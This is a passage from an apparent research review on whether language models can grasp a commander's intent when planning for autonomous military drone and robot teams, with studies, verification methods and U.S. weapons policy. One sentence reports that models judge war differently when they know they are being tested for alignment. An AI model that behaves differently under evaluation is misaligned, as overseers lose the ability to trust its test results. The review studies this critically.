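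*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes a similar manager that redistributes work after events. The researchers tested eight models on 22 scenarios, including border patrol and mine detection, and also ran trials on different kinds of real robots. The replanning is meant to complete the original task after a failure. They leave unrecoverable failures, such as the collapsed bridge, and partial completion to future work.

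In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) used two models to command five simulated ground vehicles against five others. One model describes an overhead image, and a smaller one turns the description into orders such as attack, support or retreat. The models' team won 83 percent of its fights against a rule-based opponent and 80 percent against one trained by trial and error. These figures are rough because they come from only ten experiments per pairing.

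Each decision took about 15 seconds, long enough for a vehicle at top speed to drive the length of the 30-meter arena. The commander also received no intent from a person, so the experiment tested tactics and not whether a machine can serve someone else's purpose. Its only goal was to win, which it had learned to do partly by imitating a set of 11 rules.

### Models small enough to take along

A team that loses its radio link can replan with a language model only if it carries one. Ramos Silva and Burke tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on a laptop. The two that finished the full set of missions passed the basic flight and the flight boundary test, but failed all six missions that required several steps. The local models took about 15 to 35 seconds per decision, so a replan with 20 decisions would take roughly 5 to 12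 minutes. That delay would be barely acceptable for the bridge team and too long for a drone under fire.

Small models do better on narrower jobs. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) reports that Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, handled all ten test commands for a network of battlefield devices. Some other models did what the user asked but broke an operational policy, which is a good reason to keep the policy check separate. Sautenkov and colleagues gave each drone a two-billion-parameter model that only answers yes-or-no questions about images. They ran it on a laptop but consider it small enough for a drone's computer, where it could answer a question like "has the bridge collapsed?" without a radio link.

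*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) uses several local models to plan missions for underwater vehicles. One model picks the type of mission from a fixed list, and another compares the mission's requirements with what the vehicle can do. This comparison is one of the checks Brutzman could not express in description logic, though a language model can get it wrong. A third model then drafts a plan that the user can edit.

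For a vehicle with little computing power, it may be better to use a large model before takeoff. The model could draft dozens of responses for a decision matrix or branches for a behavior tree, and the operator could read them and object to any before the flight. This would greatly reduce the work that made such tables impractical, and the vehicle would need only a simple program to follow the finished matrix or tree. Neither would cover an event that both the model and the operator had failed to think of.

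Many drone developers seem to prefer that a language model assist onboard rather than control the vehicle directly. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 developers, and 83 percent preferred this hybrid arrangement. About 40 percent had tried to use language models in their projects. The paper reports that 19 percent of teams had a deployed system, which works out to four of the 21 developers who had tried.

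### Plans for whole forces

Researchers have also used language models at the level above vehicle tasks, to propose courses of action, which are candidate plans for a military operation. In *COA-GPT*, an early example from the Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the mission, the terrain, both sides' forces and excerpts from doctrine. The model produced several plans within seconds, and a commander could revise them in plain language.

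The plans were tested in a modified version of the game StarCraft II, in an attack across a river with four bridges. Each unit kept to its first command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. The score gave ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge, whether or not the crossing helped the mission. The "commander's feedback" was the same two prepared instructions every time. The test supports the claim that a model can plan quickly but offers little evidence that the plans matched what a particular commander wanted.

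Later work concentrates on testing the plans. *IFPV* (2026) combines several planning agents with a simulated adversary, because a language model's rating of a plan may reflect only how plausible the text sounds. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) discusses AI-supported wargames as a way to analyze courses of action. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticizes the common practice of scoring tactical success, since rewarding casualties or captured ground could favor needless attrition. It calls for tests of legal and ethical limits. A plan could still score well on all these measures after the reason for the operation had disappeared.

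### Following a purpose

On Holder's scale, the voice parser mostly handles basic commands, and most missions flown through MCP are not much harder. UAV-SwarmAgent reaches the fourth type because its operator never says where to look, so the model has to select which places to inspect. The simulated rescue by Mendoza and colleagues comes closest to the fifth type, adaptation from the goal, because the model keeps changing the tasks to get people out.

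Shattuck gave company commanders an order, made it pointless, and observed how they responded. None of these experiments does the same with a robot team. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes such a case, but only as a story. A ground vehicle carrying a casualty loses contact, takes an unapproved detour to save the patient's life, and receives the commander's approval afterwards. Both the vehicle's decision and the commander's reply are invented, so the story describes desired behavior and is not evidence that a vehicle would act this way.

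A fair test would run the bridge mission many times with the words "so that a supply convoy can cross safely" and many times without them. If the team responded to the collapse the same way in both versions, the stated purpose would have made no difference. The model might not be using it, or it might be inferring a purpose from the word "bridge".

A language model that uses background knowledge to interpret an order may infer the wrong purpose. If the order said only to watch the bridge, a model might reasonably infer that friendly trucks were coming, and send a drone to stop them and direct them to the ford. But the operator might have wanted to know whether enemy trucks were using the bridge. The drone should then watch the ford secretly, and showing the drivers the way would be the worst thing it could do. Both plans are sensible responses to the order, so before the radio fails, the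 operator has to find out which purpose the model has inferred.

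## Checking whether a language model has understood the intent

An operator has to check more than whether a model's plan will run to find out which purpose the model has inferred. A plan is valid if the vehicles can carry it out, which means they have enough battery and each step creates the conditions the next one needs. It meets the written constraints if it also stays within every limit in the order. It serves the purpose only if it achieves what the commander wanted, and a plan can easily pass the first two tests but fail this one.

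Suppose that at 05:16, after Drone1 has found the ford, a model proposes this:

```
Drone1   watch the ford from the south bank
Drone2   fly down the south road, meet the convoy, lead it to the ford
Robot1   stay at the bridge
```

The vehicles are capable of every action in the plan, and none of them goes north of the river. If the convoy is close enough, the trucks will reach the water well before 06:00. But nobody has measured the river's depth. A checker that knows only the river boundary and the deadline will approve the plan, and the convoy may drive into water that is too deep for it.

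### Translating the order into logic

One check is to have the model translate the order into a formal language, so that conventional software can compare the plan with the result. With temporal logic, this takes four steps:

1. The model picks out the phrases that describe facts and turns each into a proposition, such as `convoy_across`.
2. It combines the propositions into a formula.
3. A parser rejects any formula with faulty syntax.
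4. A model checker confirms that the plan satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample.

A planning language works similarly. Engineers describe each action by what it requires and what it changes, and the model writes the starting situation and the goal. A validator then goes through the plan, updates the situation after each action, and tests whether the goal holds at the end.

The parser, the model checker and the validator are dependable, so the main risk is that the language model mistranslates the intent. For example, if it wrongly translates the purpose as "eventually convoy_at_ford", the software can correctly prove that the plan above satisfies that formula, but the proof won't show that the plan achieves the commander's purpose.

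Models are good at picking out the phrases. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini scored between 93 and 98 percent on this step across seven datasets. Combining them is harder. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate 15 requirements from real software specifications, five times each. The share of correct translations ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. Newer models would probably score higher, but an operator could easily miss the kind of mistakes these models made.

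The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right only 17 percent of the time. The same mistake with an order such as "the drones may leave the bridge, except while the convoy is in sight" would look like this:

```
Written:  always (not convoy_in_sight → may_leave)
Needed:   always (convoy_in_sight → not may_leave)
```

The written formula permits the drones to leave when there is no convoy but doesn't require them to stay when there is one, so a drone could abandon the bridge in front of the trucks and still satisfy the formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls such cases "silent failures" because the formula is valid but has the wrong meaning. In one of its aerospace examples, GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain "not".

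The most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's count was leaving out part of the requirement. This is worrying for commander's intent because a translator might drop a phrase like "so that a supply convoy can cross safely". *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which plans spacecraft maneuvers, makes gaps easier to see by prompting the model to fill in only the fields the command supports and leave the rest blank. For the bridge order, a field for the greatest safe water depth would stay empty instead of containing a plausible guess.

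### Comparing several translations

Software can also request several translations and check whether they agree. If three translators were each wrong 25 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only about 1.6 percent of the time. But their errors may not be independent, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead all three in the same way.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated translations by a single model. GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits, and got about half of them wrong. Its translations were wrong 77.8 percent of the time when repeated attempts disagreed and 37.5 percent of the time when they agreed. So disagreement is a good reason to stop, but agreement is weak evidence that the translation is right. Some of the errors may be defensible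 readings, because the benchmarks include 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

Another test is to reword the order. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides the variation in a model's answers into the part due to what the user wants, the part due to how the user phrases it, and what remains. If a model understands its users, its answers should depend mostly on what they want. Among five LLaMA and Gemma models, the larger ones usually did better, but often not by much. At the bridge, the operator could phrase the order in five ways and compare what the model would do after a collapse. If the team warns the convoy under three wordings and films rubble under the other two, the operator learns that the phrasing affects the plan, which a single plan would not show.

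### Reading the interpretation back

An operator who can't read logic can check a plain-language version of the formula. The program that writes this version should have access only to the formula. If it also has the original order, it can repeat the operator's own words and hide the mistake. For the bridge, it might produce:

> The drones film the bridge until 06:00. No vehicle goes north of the river.

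An attentive operator will notice that the convoy is missing from the read-back. The read-back resembles Sherman's letter to Grant, except that Sherman also described what he would do, which gave Grant more to object to. Adding the sentence "If the bridge collapses, the drones keep filming it" would make the read-back more useful.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a system in which people with no training in temporal logic check the meaning of the finished formula and give feedback. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest also showing the formula as a timeline.

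Wang and colleagues automated the comparison. One model turned the formula back into words, and another checked whether the words matched the instruction. They combined this check with the test of repeated translations to give each formula a suspicion score. A wrong formula got a higher score than a right one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The system can then refuse to pass on suspicious formulas. When at most 10 percent of all instructions could be both accepted and translated wrongly, it accepted about 35 percent. Refusals don't count as errors, so up to about 29 percent of the accepted formulas could be wrong within that limit. Under the same limit, the system accepted 89 percent of the translations from a model trained specifically for a spatial logic.

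### Asking when the readings diverge

A system that finds two plausible readings can ask the operator which one they meant. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it samples several answers from a language model and keeps those that meet a frequency cutoff, which is set using examples with known translations. If more than one answer is left, a second model narrows the choice, and if that fails, the user decides.

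Suppose six of ten samples attach 06:00 to the convoy's crossing and four attach it to the watch. If neither reading is ruled out, the system could show the operator both formulas, but it would be better to ask about a case where they differ: "If the convoy hasn't crossed by 06:00, should the drones stay?"

Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99 percent with very little help from users. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5 to 4 percent. The tasks were deliveries with four robot actions, such as picking up a box. The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same range as the calibration examples and that the user chooses correctly. It may not cover an order whose most important words describe a purpose, because that is a different kind of instruction. The system also won't ask about something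 that every sample has left out.

Questions to the operator also have to come before 05:10. A vehicle that receives an order later, perhaps from the convoy's leader at the roadside, may have to interpret it alone. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) describe a translator built for this situation and small enough for a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. It selects answers from fixed lists instead of writing text, so every formula it produces is valid. On a new benchmark, Mine Rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tested. But it doesn't ask the user any questions, and they note that a valid formula can still differ from the intended one.

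### Simulating the plan first

Simulation tests the order, the translation and the plan together. Before the mission, the software runs the plan in a simulator and introduces an event that makes the task pointless, such as a collapse at 05:12. The operator watches how the team responds, corrects the order if necessary, and runs the simulation again. This is Shattuck's experiment with the machine in the role of company commander. The operator doesn't need to know formal logic to judge the result. If each run takes 30 seconds to watch, the operator can watch 24 in 12 minutes.

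The simulator can reveal only problems that it models. The plan to lead the convoy to the ford will appear to succeed unless the simulator includes water depth and the weight of the trucks. Somebody also has to think of the events to simulate, though a language model could suggest many that a tired operator would miss.

### Fitting a model to one decision-maker

Even a perfect translation of the intent leaves some choices on which good officers disagree. Ordinary tests compare a machine's answer with the right one, but experts accept no single right answer for these decisions. DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in 2022, set out to evaluate them, beginning with battlefield triage, where a medic with too little time and equipment has to choose whom to treat. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), program manager Matt Turek describes the goal of developing an alignment score,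 based on the attributes of trusted people, that would help establish how far to trust an algorithm.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, staying with current patients, rewarding moral merit, and doing the most good overall. Each scenario has choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers told a model which level to show and counted how often it picked a matching choice.

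They also found a way to correct for a model's own leanings. They asked each question five times with instructions for a high level and five times with instructions for a low one, then subtracted the votes. Suppose the target is high risk aversion:

| Choice | Votes when told to avoid risk | Votes when told to accept risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | **+1** |

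A simple majority vote would select A, but the model favors A regardless of the instruction. B gains votes when the instruction changes, so the method selects B.

Without instructions, Llama 2 13B matched about half of the high targets and half of the low ones. With instructions and this voting method, it matched 83 percent of the high targets and 86 percent of the low ones. Falcon 7B stayed below 50 percent on both. These models are long out of date, and the scenarios were fairly easy because their writers made the link between choice and attribute obvious. The test measured whether a model can follow an instruction such as "avoid risk", but did not compare the model's choices with those of a particular medic.

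The attributes can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the unadjusted model treats an injured thief first because the thief's wounds are worse. When set to value moral merit highly, the model first treats the person who tried to stop the thief.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method by one of the program's contractors. The language model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose the operator at the bridge has a caution level of 0.7. The model rates leading the trucks to the ford at 0.1 for caution, and stopping them until someone measures the water at 0.9. Since 0.9 is closer to 0.7, the team stops the trucks. But if the model misclassifies the ford as shallow, it might rate leading the trucks there at 0.8. That option would then be the closest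 match, and the team would lead a cautious operator's trucks into deep water.

The program's evaluators then tested whether people trust a machine that decides as they do. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each participant on four attributes, such as how much they favored casualties from their own unit, and showed them decisions by several AI systems. Participants trusted the systems more when the decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which would account for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When made to choose, they picked the aligned system over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time.

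British and American researchers ran similar trials in October 2025. They told participants only afterwards that the "medic" they had been judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the defense laboratory Dstl. Withholding that fact should separate trust in the decisions from attitudes toward machines, but the announcement gave no results.

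These attributes resemble the expressives in Gustavsson's model of intent, with the advantage that researchers measure them instead of asking commanders to describe their own style. They help with how an order is carried out. A medic's purpose stays the same throughout triage, so the experiments don't test whether a model can tell that a task has lost its purpose. A profile measured in advance may also go out of date, since the drone crews' priorities shifted in Schneider's study.

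How closely a model's values must match its user's depends on what the model can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with whatever problem comes up requires nearly perfect alignment, while a drone that can only move its camera along the south bank needs much less.

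### Tests in military planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how current models handle a commander's guidance. It tested 20 models on ten crisis scenarios. The models received the documents a military staff would receive at the start of a crisis and were asked for a mission analysis, which defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the scenarios, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them.

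The models did best when they could carry information forward and worst when they had to anticipate what the commander would need:

| What the brief had to provide | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

The models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that called for an unstated judgment. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, a brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of killings. But it never explained how the task of protecting civilians would serve the larger aim of weakening the regime.

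About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. This makes a read-back less useful, because an operator can correct a wrong sentence more easily than notice a missing one. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by people, so the scores don't show that officers would do better. The four planners who graded a sample of the models' work agreed only moderately with one another. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had a different task, but they also often missed their superior's intent.

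A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of older language models with those of 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed in individual actions. Part of the difference came from how much violence each model treated as appropriate under a given strategic instruction. A commander who writes "deter further attacks" could therefore get a different level of force from the same order after a software update changes the model.

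*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a stated intent makes a difference. Eighteen people typed their commander's intent for the board game Risk. The software then played in one of three ways: following the intent, ignoring it and trying only to win, or deliberately working against it. The participants rated how well the play matched what they wanted, and the study reports that its structured form of intent improved alignment. The comparison with a system that only tries to win is useful because sensible play can match the intent by accident. But the result rests on the ratings of 18 people, and the experiment was not designed to create situations in which an order became pointless.

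A model that does well in a test may do worse in an operation, because its judgments can depend on whether it is being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. Evaluators should therefore make some trials look like ordinary missions.

### General knowledge and this unit's understanding

Advocates of using language models argue that the models' broad knowledge supplies much of the missing implicit intent. The bridge order partly supports this argument. Most of what a trained officer would add to the order comes from military training, law or ordinary morality. Manuals and books cover these subjects at length, and a model has probably learned more of this material than any lieutenant.

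Skeptics reply that the model guesses what would usually be right. A particular unit has its own procedures, history with a commander and perhaps meaning for "delay", none of which appears in public text. The model's prose is equally confident whether or not the guess fits the unit. The 37.5 percent of consistent translations that were wrong are good evidence for this. Disagreement between translations does give some warning, though, so it is too strong to say that there is "no sign" of a wrong guess.

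The skeptics may overrate how well units understand their commanders. In Shattuck's small sample, officers who had served longer under their commander were no better at matching his intent. But the skeptics' objection is convincing for values that belong to the operator, because a model can't infer from general knowledge how much this operator would risk to get this convoy across on time. The model should leave the acceptable risk blank and ask the operator while it still has radio contact.

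## What reached fielded systems and why most formal representations did not

Most uncrewed systems in service follow instructions about places, times and limits, while a person keeps track of the purpose. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes the usual American arrangement as at least one trained operator per drone, who directs it constantly by remote control except during the most basic tasks. The vehicle itself stores only a few settings. A team at the bridge that had nothing else would behave like this:

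| Setting | At the bridge | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint plan | Circle over the bridge until 06:00 | Films the rubble |
| Lost-link setting | Fly home after five minutes without a signal | Leaves at 05:15 with a recording of the collapse |
| Geographic limit | Stay south of the river | Still applies |
| Preset priorities | Film trucks before cars | No effect |
| Message format | Report sightings in a standard form | Reports wait for a working radio |

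STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, is the nearest thing to a common language for them. *Advances in Systems and Technologies Toward Interoperating Operational Military C2 and Simulation* (Pullen and Khimeche, 2014) describes a drone simulation that Canada connected to Battle Management Language (BML). The simulation accepted BML orders only after software had translated them into the STANAG 4586 format. The translation presumably dropped any reason given in the order, because the standard is for controlling an aircraft and its equipment.

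Formal orders got further in headquarters and training. France linked its division and brigade command system to a simulation for comparing courses of action, and later worked with Germany on training with linked national systems.

### A forecast for 2025

Pullen and Khimeche opened their paper with a scenario set in 2025, in which NATO sends a multinational brigade on a peacekeeping mission and three nations quickly connect their command systems and simulations over a secure network to train together. They conceded that this might never happen, but thought it "very well may be realized" by then if progress continued.

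Pullen and Khimeche were right about the standards. They called for a new generation, and C2SIM arrived in 2020. But TNO still describes connecting systems just by turning them on as a long-term aim, and there seems to be no public account of a NATO brigade preparing for a real mission this way. The forecast relied on technical progress, which had been quick between the 2009 and 2013 experiments. Pullen and Khimeche also pointed out that there were no training events good enough to convince the officers who run operations, and better software alone could not provide such events.

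Even if the forecast had fully come true, it would not have helped the team at the bridge. In the scene, people command other people and use the simulations to rehearse.

### Why formal orders stopped there

There are several plausible explanations. Nobody has compared them in a controlled way, but individual cases give each a partial test.

By 2003, the U.S. Army had done much of the laborious work of encoding its doctrine. Its prototype held the vocabulary of the Army's manual of operational terms as data tables, along with rules from the Army's task list and training plans. Labor therefore can't be the main reason the Army didn't go on to field the language. Labor is a greater obstacle to encoding responses to surprises, which quickly fill a decision matrix, and to encoding doctrine for alliances, because each member has its own.

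Free text is a stronger candidate explanation because it made formal orders harder to implement, but avoiding it evidently wasn't enough to get them into service. In the NATO experiments, Norway's command system could express its orders in a NATO data model, and Pullen and Khimeche report that its BML interface was easy to develop. The Dutch system had free-text plans, so it also needed a gateway and an editor. Even so, Norway's work got only as far as research vehicles.

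The standard was also late. A study group recommended it in 2005, and the delay led the leaders of the drafting group to publish an analysis of the causes. By 2013 four formats were in circulation, and no system in NATO's final demonstration used the full version of the official one. Companies would have had good reason to wait before building the standard into their products.

A vehicle that can't choose between plans doesn't need a representation of the commander's purpose. If an operator controls it all the time, only the operator needs to know the reason for the task. This explains well why ordinary drones don't carry such a representation, but not why DARPA's CODE aircraft apparently carried objectives and plays without the reasons behind them, even though they could replan as a team after losing contact. The ability to choose between plans seems necessary, but not sufficient, for a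 fielded vehicle to carry a formal representation of purpose.

Sponsorship probably mattered too, because the organizations that paid for formal orders mostly wanted better simulations. The 2003 prototype came from a U.S. Army program for connecting simulations to command systems. The Defense Modeling and Simulation Office supported the next version, and NATO's Modelling and Simulation Group ran the experiments and showed the results each year at a training conference in Florida. The group's founding proposal mentioned robotic systems, but the participants brought command systems and simulations. However, projects with other sponsors also failed to enter service. For example, the Air Force Research Laboratory never planned to field Golden Horde's software on the bomb that carried it.

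Certification can block a system that already works. In 2013, security rules kept an American command system out of NATO's final demonstration. The United States also requires senior officials to review weapons. That requirement doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it can't be the reason camera drones also lack a representation of the mission's purpose.

Commanders may also not want to specify more than they must. The evidence for this is indirect but comes from real practice. Most of the intent statements in Klein's sample lacked the higher-level goals, although their writers were free to use ordinary prose. An editor that rejects incomplete orders would have forced them to enter something, but not necessarily anything useful. Officers also have good reasons to leave out detail, which takes time to write, restricts subordinates and goes out of date. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit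 quoted Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, who wanted people to command vehicles without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

Simple vehicles and brief orders probably reinforced each other. Officers have little reason to write down a purpose that no vehicle can use, and manufacturers have little reason to build software for purposes that orders don't contain. Language models give officers more reason to include the purpose, since the models can make some use of one written in plain prose, but they don't help when an order omits it.

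### Parts that survived in other products

This account may be too pessimistic, because laboratory software often reaches users as part of other systems. Saab supported rebuilding the BML server on its own commercial software and produced a BML-enabled version of its battalion command system. CODE's algorithms went to the Naval Air Systems Command. The interfaces for Collaborative Combat Aircraft separate mission decisions from flight control, as agent researchers had done on small aircraft 20 years earlier. Programs that check a language model's output for unknown places and forbidden actions do much the same job as Schade's editor.

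The objection is fair for tasks, limits and reports. It is weaker for Saab's products, because building a version for a NATO demonstration doesn't show that any army uses it. Formal purposes and end states seem to have had no comparable success. Hieb and Schade's rule for intent and Gustavsson's expressives have influenced other researchers, but the aircraft programs show no sign of them and use priorities, plays and directives from a pilot.

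### What U.S. policy requires of weapons

U.S. policy refers to commanders' intentions, but only for weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, to complete each engagement within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator. The same rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

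This requires weapons to recognize when to stop or ask, the last of the four abilities from the bridge example. But the intentions in the directive are mainly limits. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a bridge by 06:00 to stop an enemy column, and at 05:40 the column turns back. A weapon that destroys the bridge at 05:50 is on time and in the right place, although the commander might now prefer to keep the bridge. A strict reviewer could object, because the directive also mentions other relevant constraints, but the directive doesn't require the weapon to carry the reason for the strike.

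Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Before development, the officials must verify that the design keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to non-targets consistent with that intent. The checks before fielding include neither point, though the general policy requires testing and training to provide confidence about time and area.

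The U.S. Department of Defense requires testing in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, including analysis of unanticipated behavior. After the initial operational tests, the department's testing director can order more tests for each new operating state. A change to the table of transitions between states may require retesting the whole system. These rules suit a behavior tree or a synthesized controller, whose states engineers can list. It is much less clear how testers would apply them to a language model that drafts plans in flight, because each plan could count as a new state.

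The directive sets no pass mark for consistency with intent, and a demanding one would be expensive to meet. If a weapon does what its commander would want in all 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it goes wrong in no more than 1 percent of similar situations. Somebody would have to judge every trial, and a major software change could require repeating them all. The directive requires testers to use simulation whenever feasible, which would make 300 trials affordable, but the trials would cover only the unexpected situations that somebody had thought to model.

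### Pressure to change the directive

The department first issued the directive in 2012. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits. Officials then repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were going through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't tell how strictly reviewers interpret a commander's intentions.

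On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Public sources don't make clear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but a weapon that takes three years to develop might face three sets of rules.

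Critics object mainly to the speed. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally closes its bases to American forces. The weapon might stay within its time and area limits throughout, which is another reason not to treat those limits as a full account of intent. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contends that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

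Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee's defense bill would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the department to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, but that it doesn't specify what human judgment should look like. The incident reports would probably be more useful than the general wording, because they would show what weapons did when a situation changed.

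Allied forces have their own versions of the rule. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. It offers draft procedures for units because Australia's formal doctrine process hasn't released any. The different formulations create a problem like the one NATO had with "seize", because two allies can agree on the wording of an order to a shared group of weapons and still expect different amounts of human control.

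### The orchestrator challenge

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge avoids two of the obstacles that held back BML. Officers can give orders in ordinary language, and the work doesn't have to wait for a standards committee. An orchestrator turns one operator's voice, text or touch instructions into coordinated tasks for a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit launched the challenge with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy on January 13, 2026, offering up to $100 million in awards.

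Companies had 12 days to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within 10 days of being notified. The organizers planned increasingly difficult sprints over about six months. A company that fails a sprint drops out, and no company can join after the first sprint. Successful companies can move straight to follow-on contracts, which researchers working on formal orders never had.

Donovan wanted the language to cover "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which make up a good part of commander's intent. A desired effect can be an end state, such as a convoy safely across a river, and priorities can determine whether a late crossing is better than a risky one. Purpose isn't on the list, though an operator could include it in a plain-language order.

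The sample commands that Breaking Defense quotes from the guidance for companies are much simpler. In one, the operator puts five craft into a formation. In another, vehicles hold their position, save their batteries and wait for more tasks unless a threat crosses a certain line. The first is a basic command on Holder's scale, and the second adds one exception that the operator foresaw, like a row in a decision matrix. An orchestrator could carry out both without being able to judge whether a task still made sense.

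The requirements for communications are more demanding. The software has to work over intermittent links, and may eventually have to run without the cloud. It must also give operators a realistic picture of whether they can reach the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control". At the bridge, the display should show after 05:10 that the drones are on their own and what they are likely to do next. The software can predict their next actions from the template if they are following a fixed play. If the drones plan with an onboard language model, the software would have to run the same model on the same information, and might still get a different plan.

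Even when operators give orders in plain language, a formal language is still needed because the orchestrator has to send machine-readable commands to the vehicles. The launch announcement specifies no common format for these commands. Each company could choose its own, which would leave the armed forces with several company-specific formats instead of one slow standard. An orchestrator also depends on the plan behind the order. If a staff uses language-model agents to draft that plan, the agents may omit something important, as the models in MA-Bench often did.

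Responsibility is also hard to assign, because an orchestrator can decide which armed vehicle goes where without firing anything itself. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from identifying a target to engaging it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition in the rules. Under this broader definition, reviewers would have to check whether the software interpreted the order correctly, as well as whether each weapon stayed within its limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update.

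On November 19, 2026, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that the program had advanced and said it would publish the results when the challenge is complete. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries the announcement, which gives no scores, error rates or winners. By then the challenge had run for ten months instead of the planned six. Such a delay is not alarming for new software, but it means there is no public evidence yet that any entrant can handle more than the sample commands.

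It will be easy to measure how fast one person can task ten vehicles, and that capability would be a real gain over one operator per drone. The measurement would show little about intent unless the organizers also ran a test like Shattuck's, with the operator out of reach, and published the results.

### Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge, another Pentagon project, focuses on finding and destroying targets. In its first experiment, on January 8, 2026, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three mock tanks in Florida almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the coordinating software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. On Auterion's account, a person supplied the most important part of the intent before the attack began, much as in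 Golden Horde.

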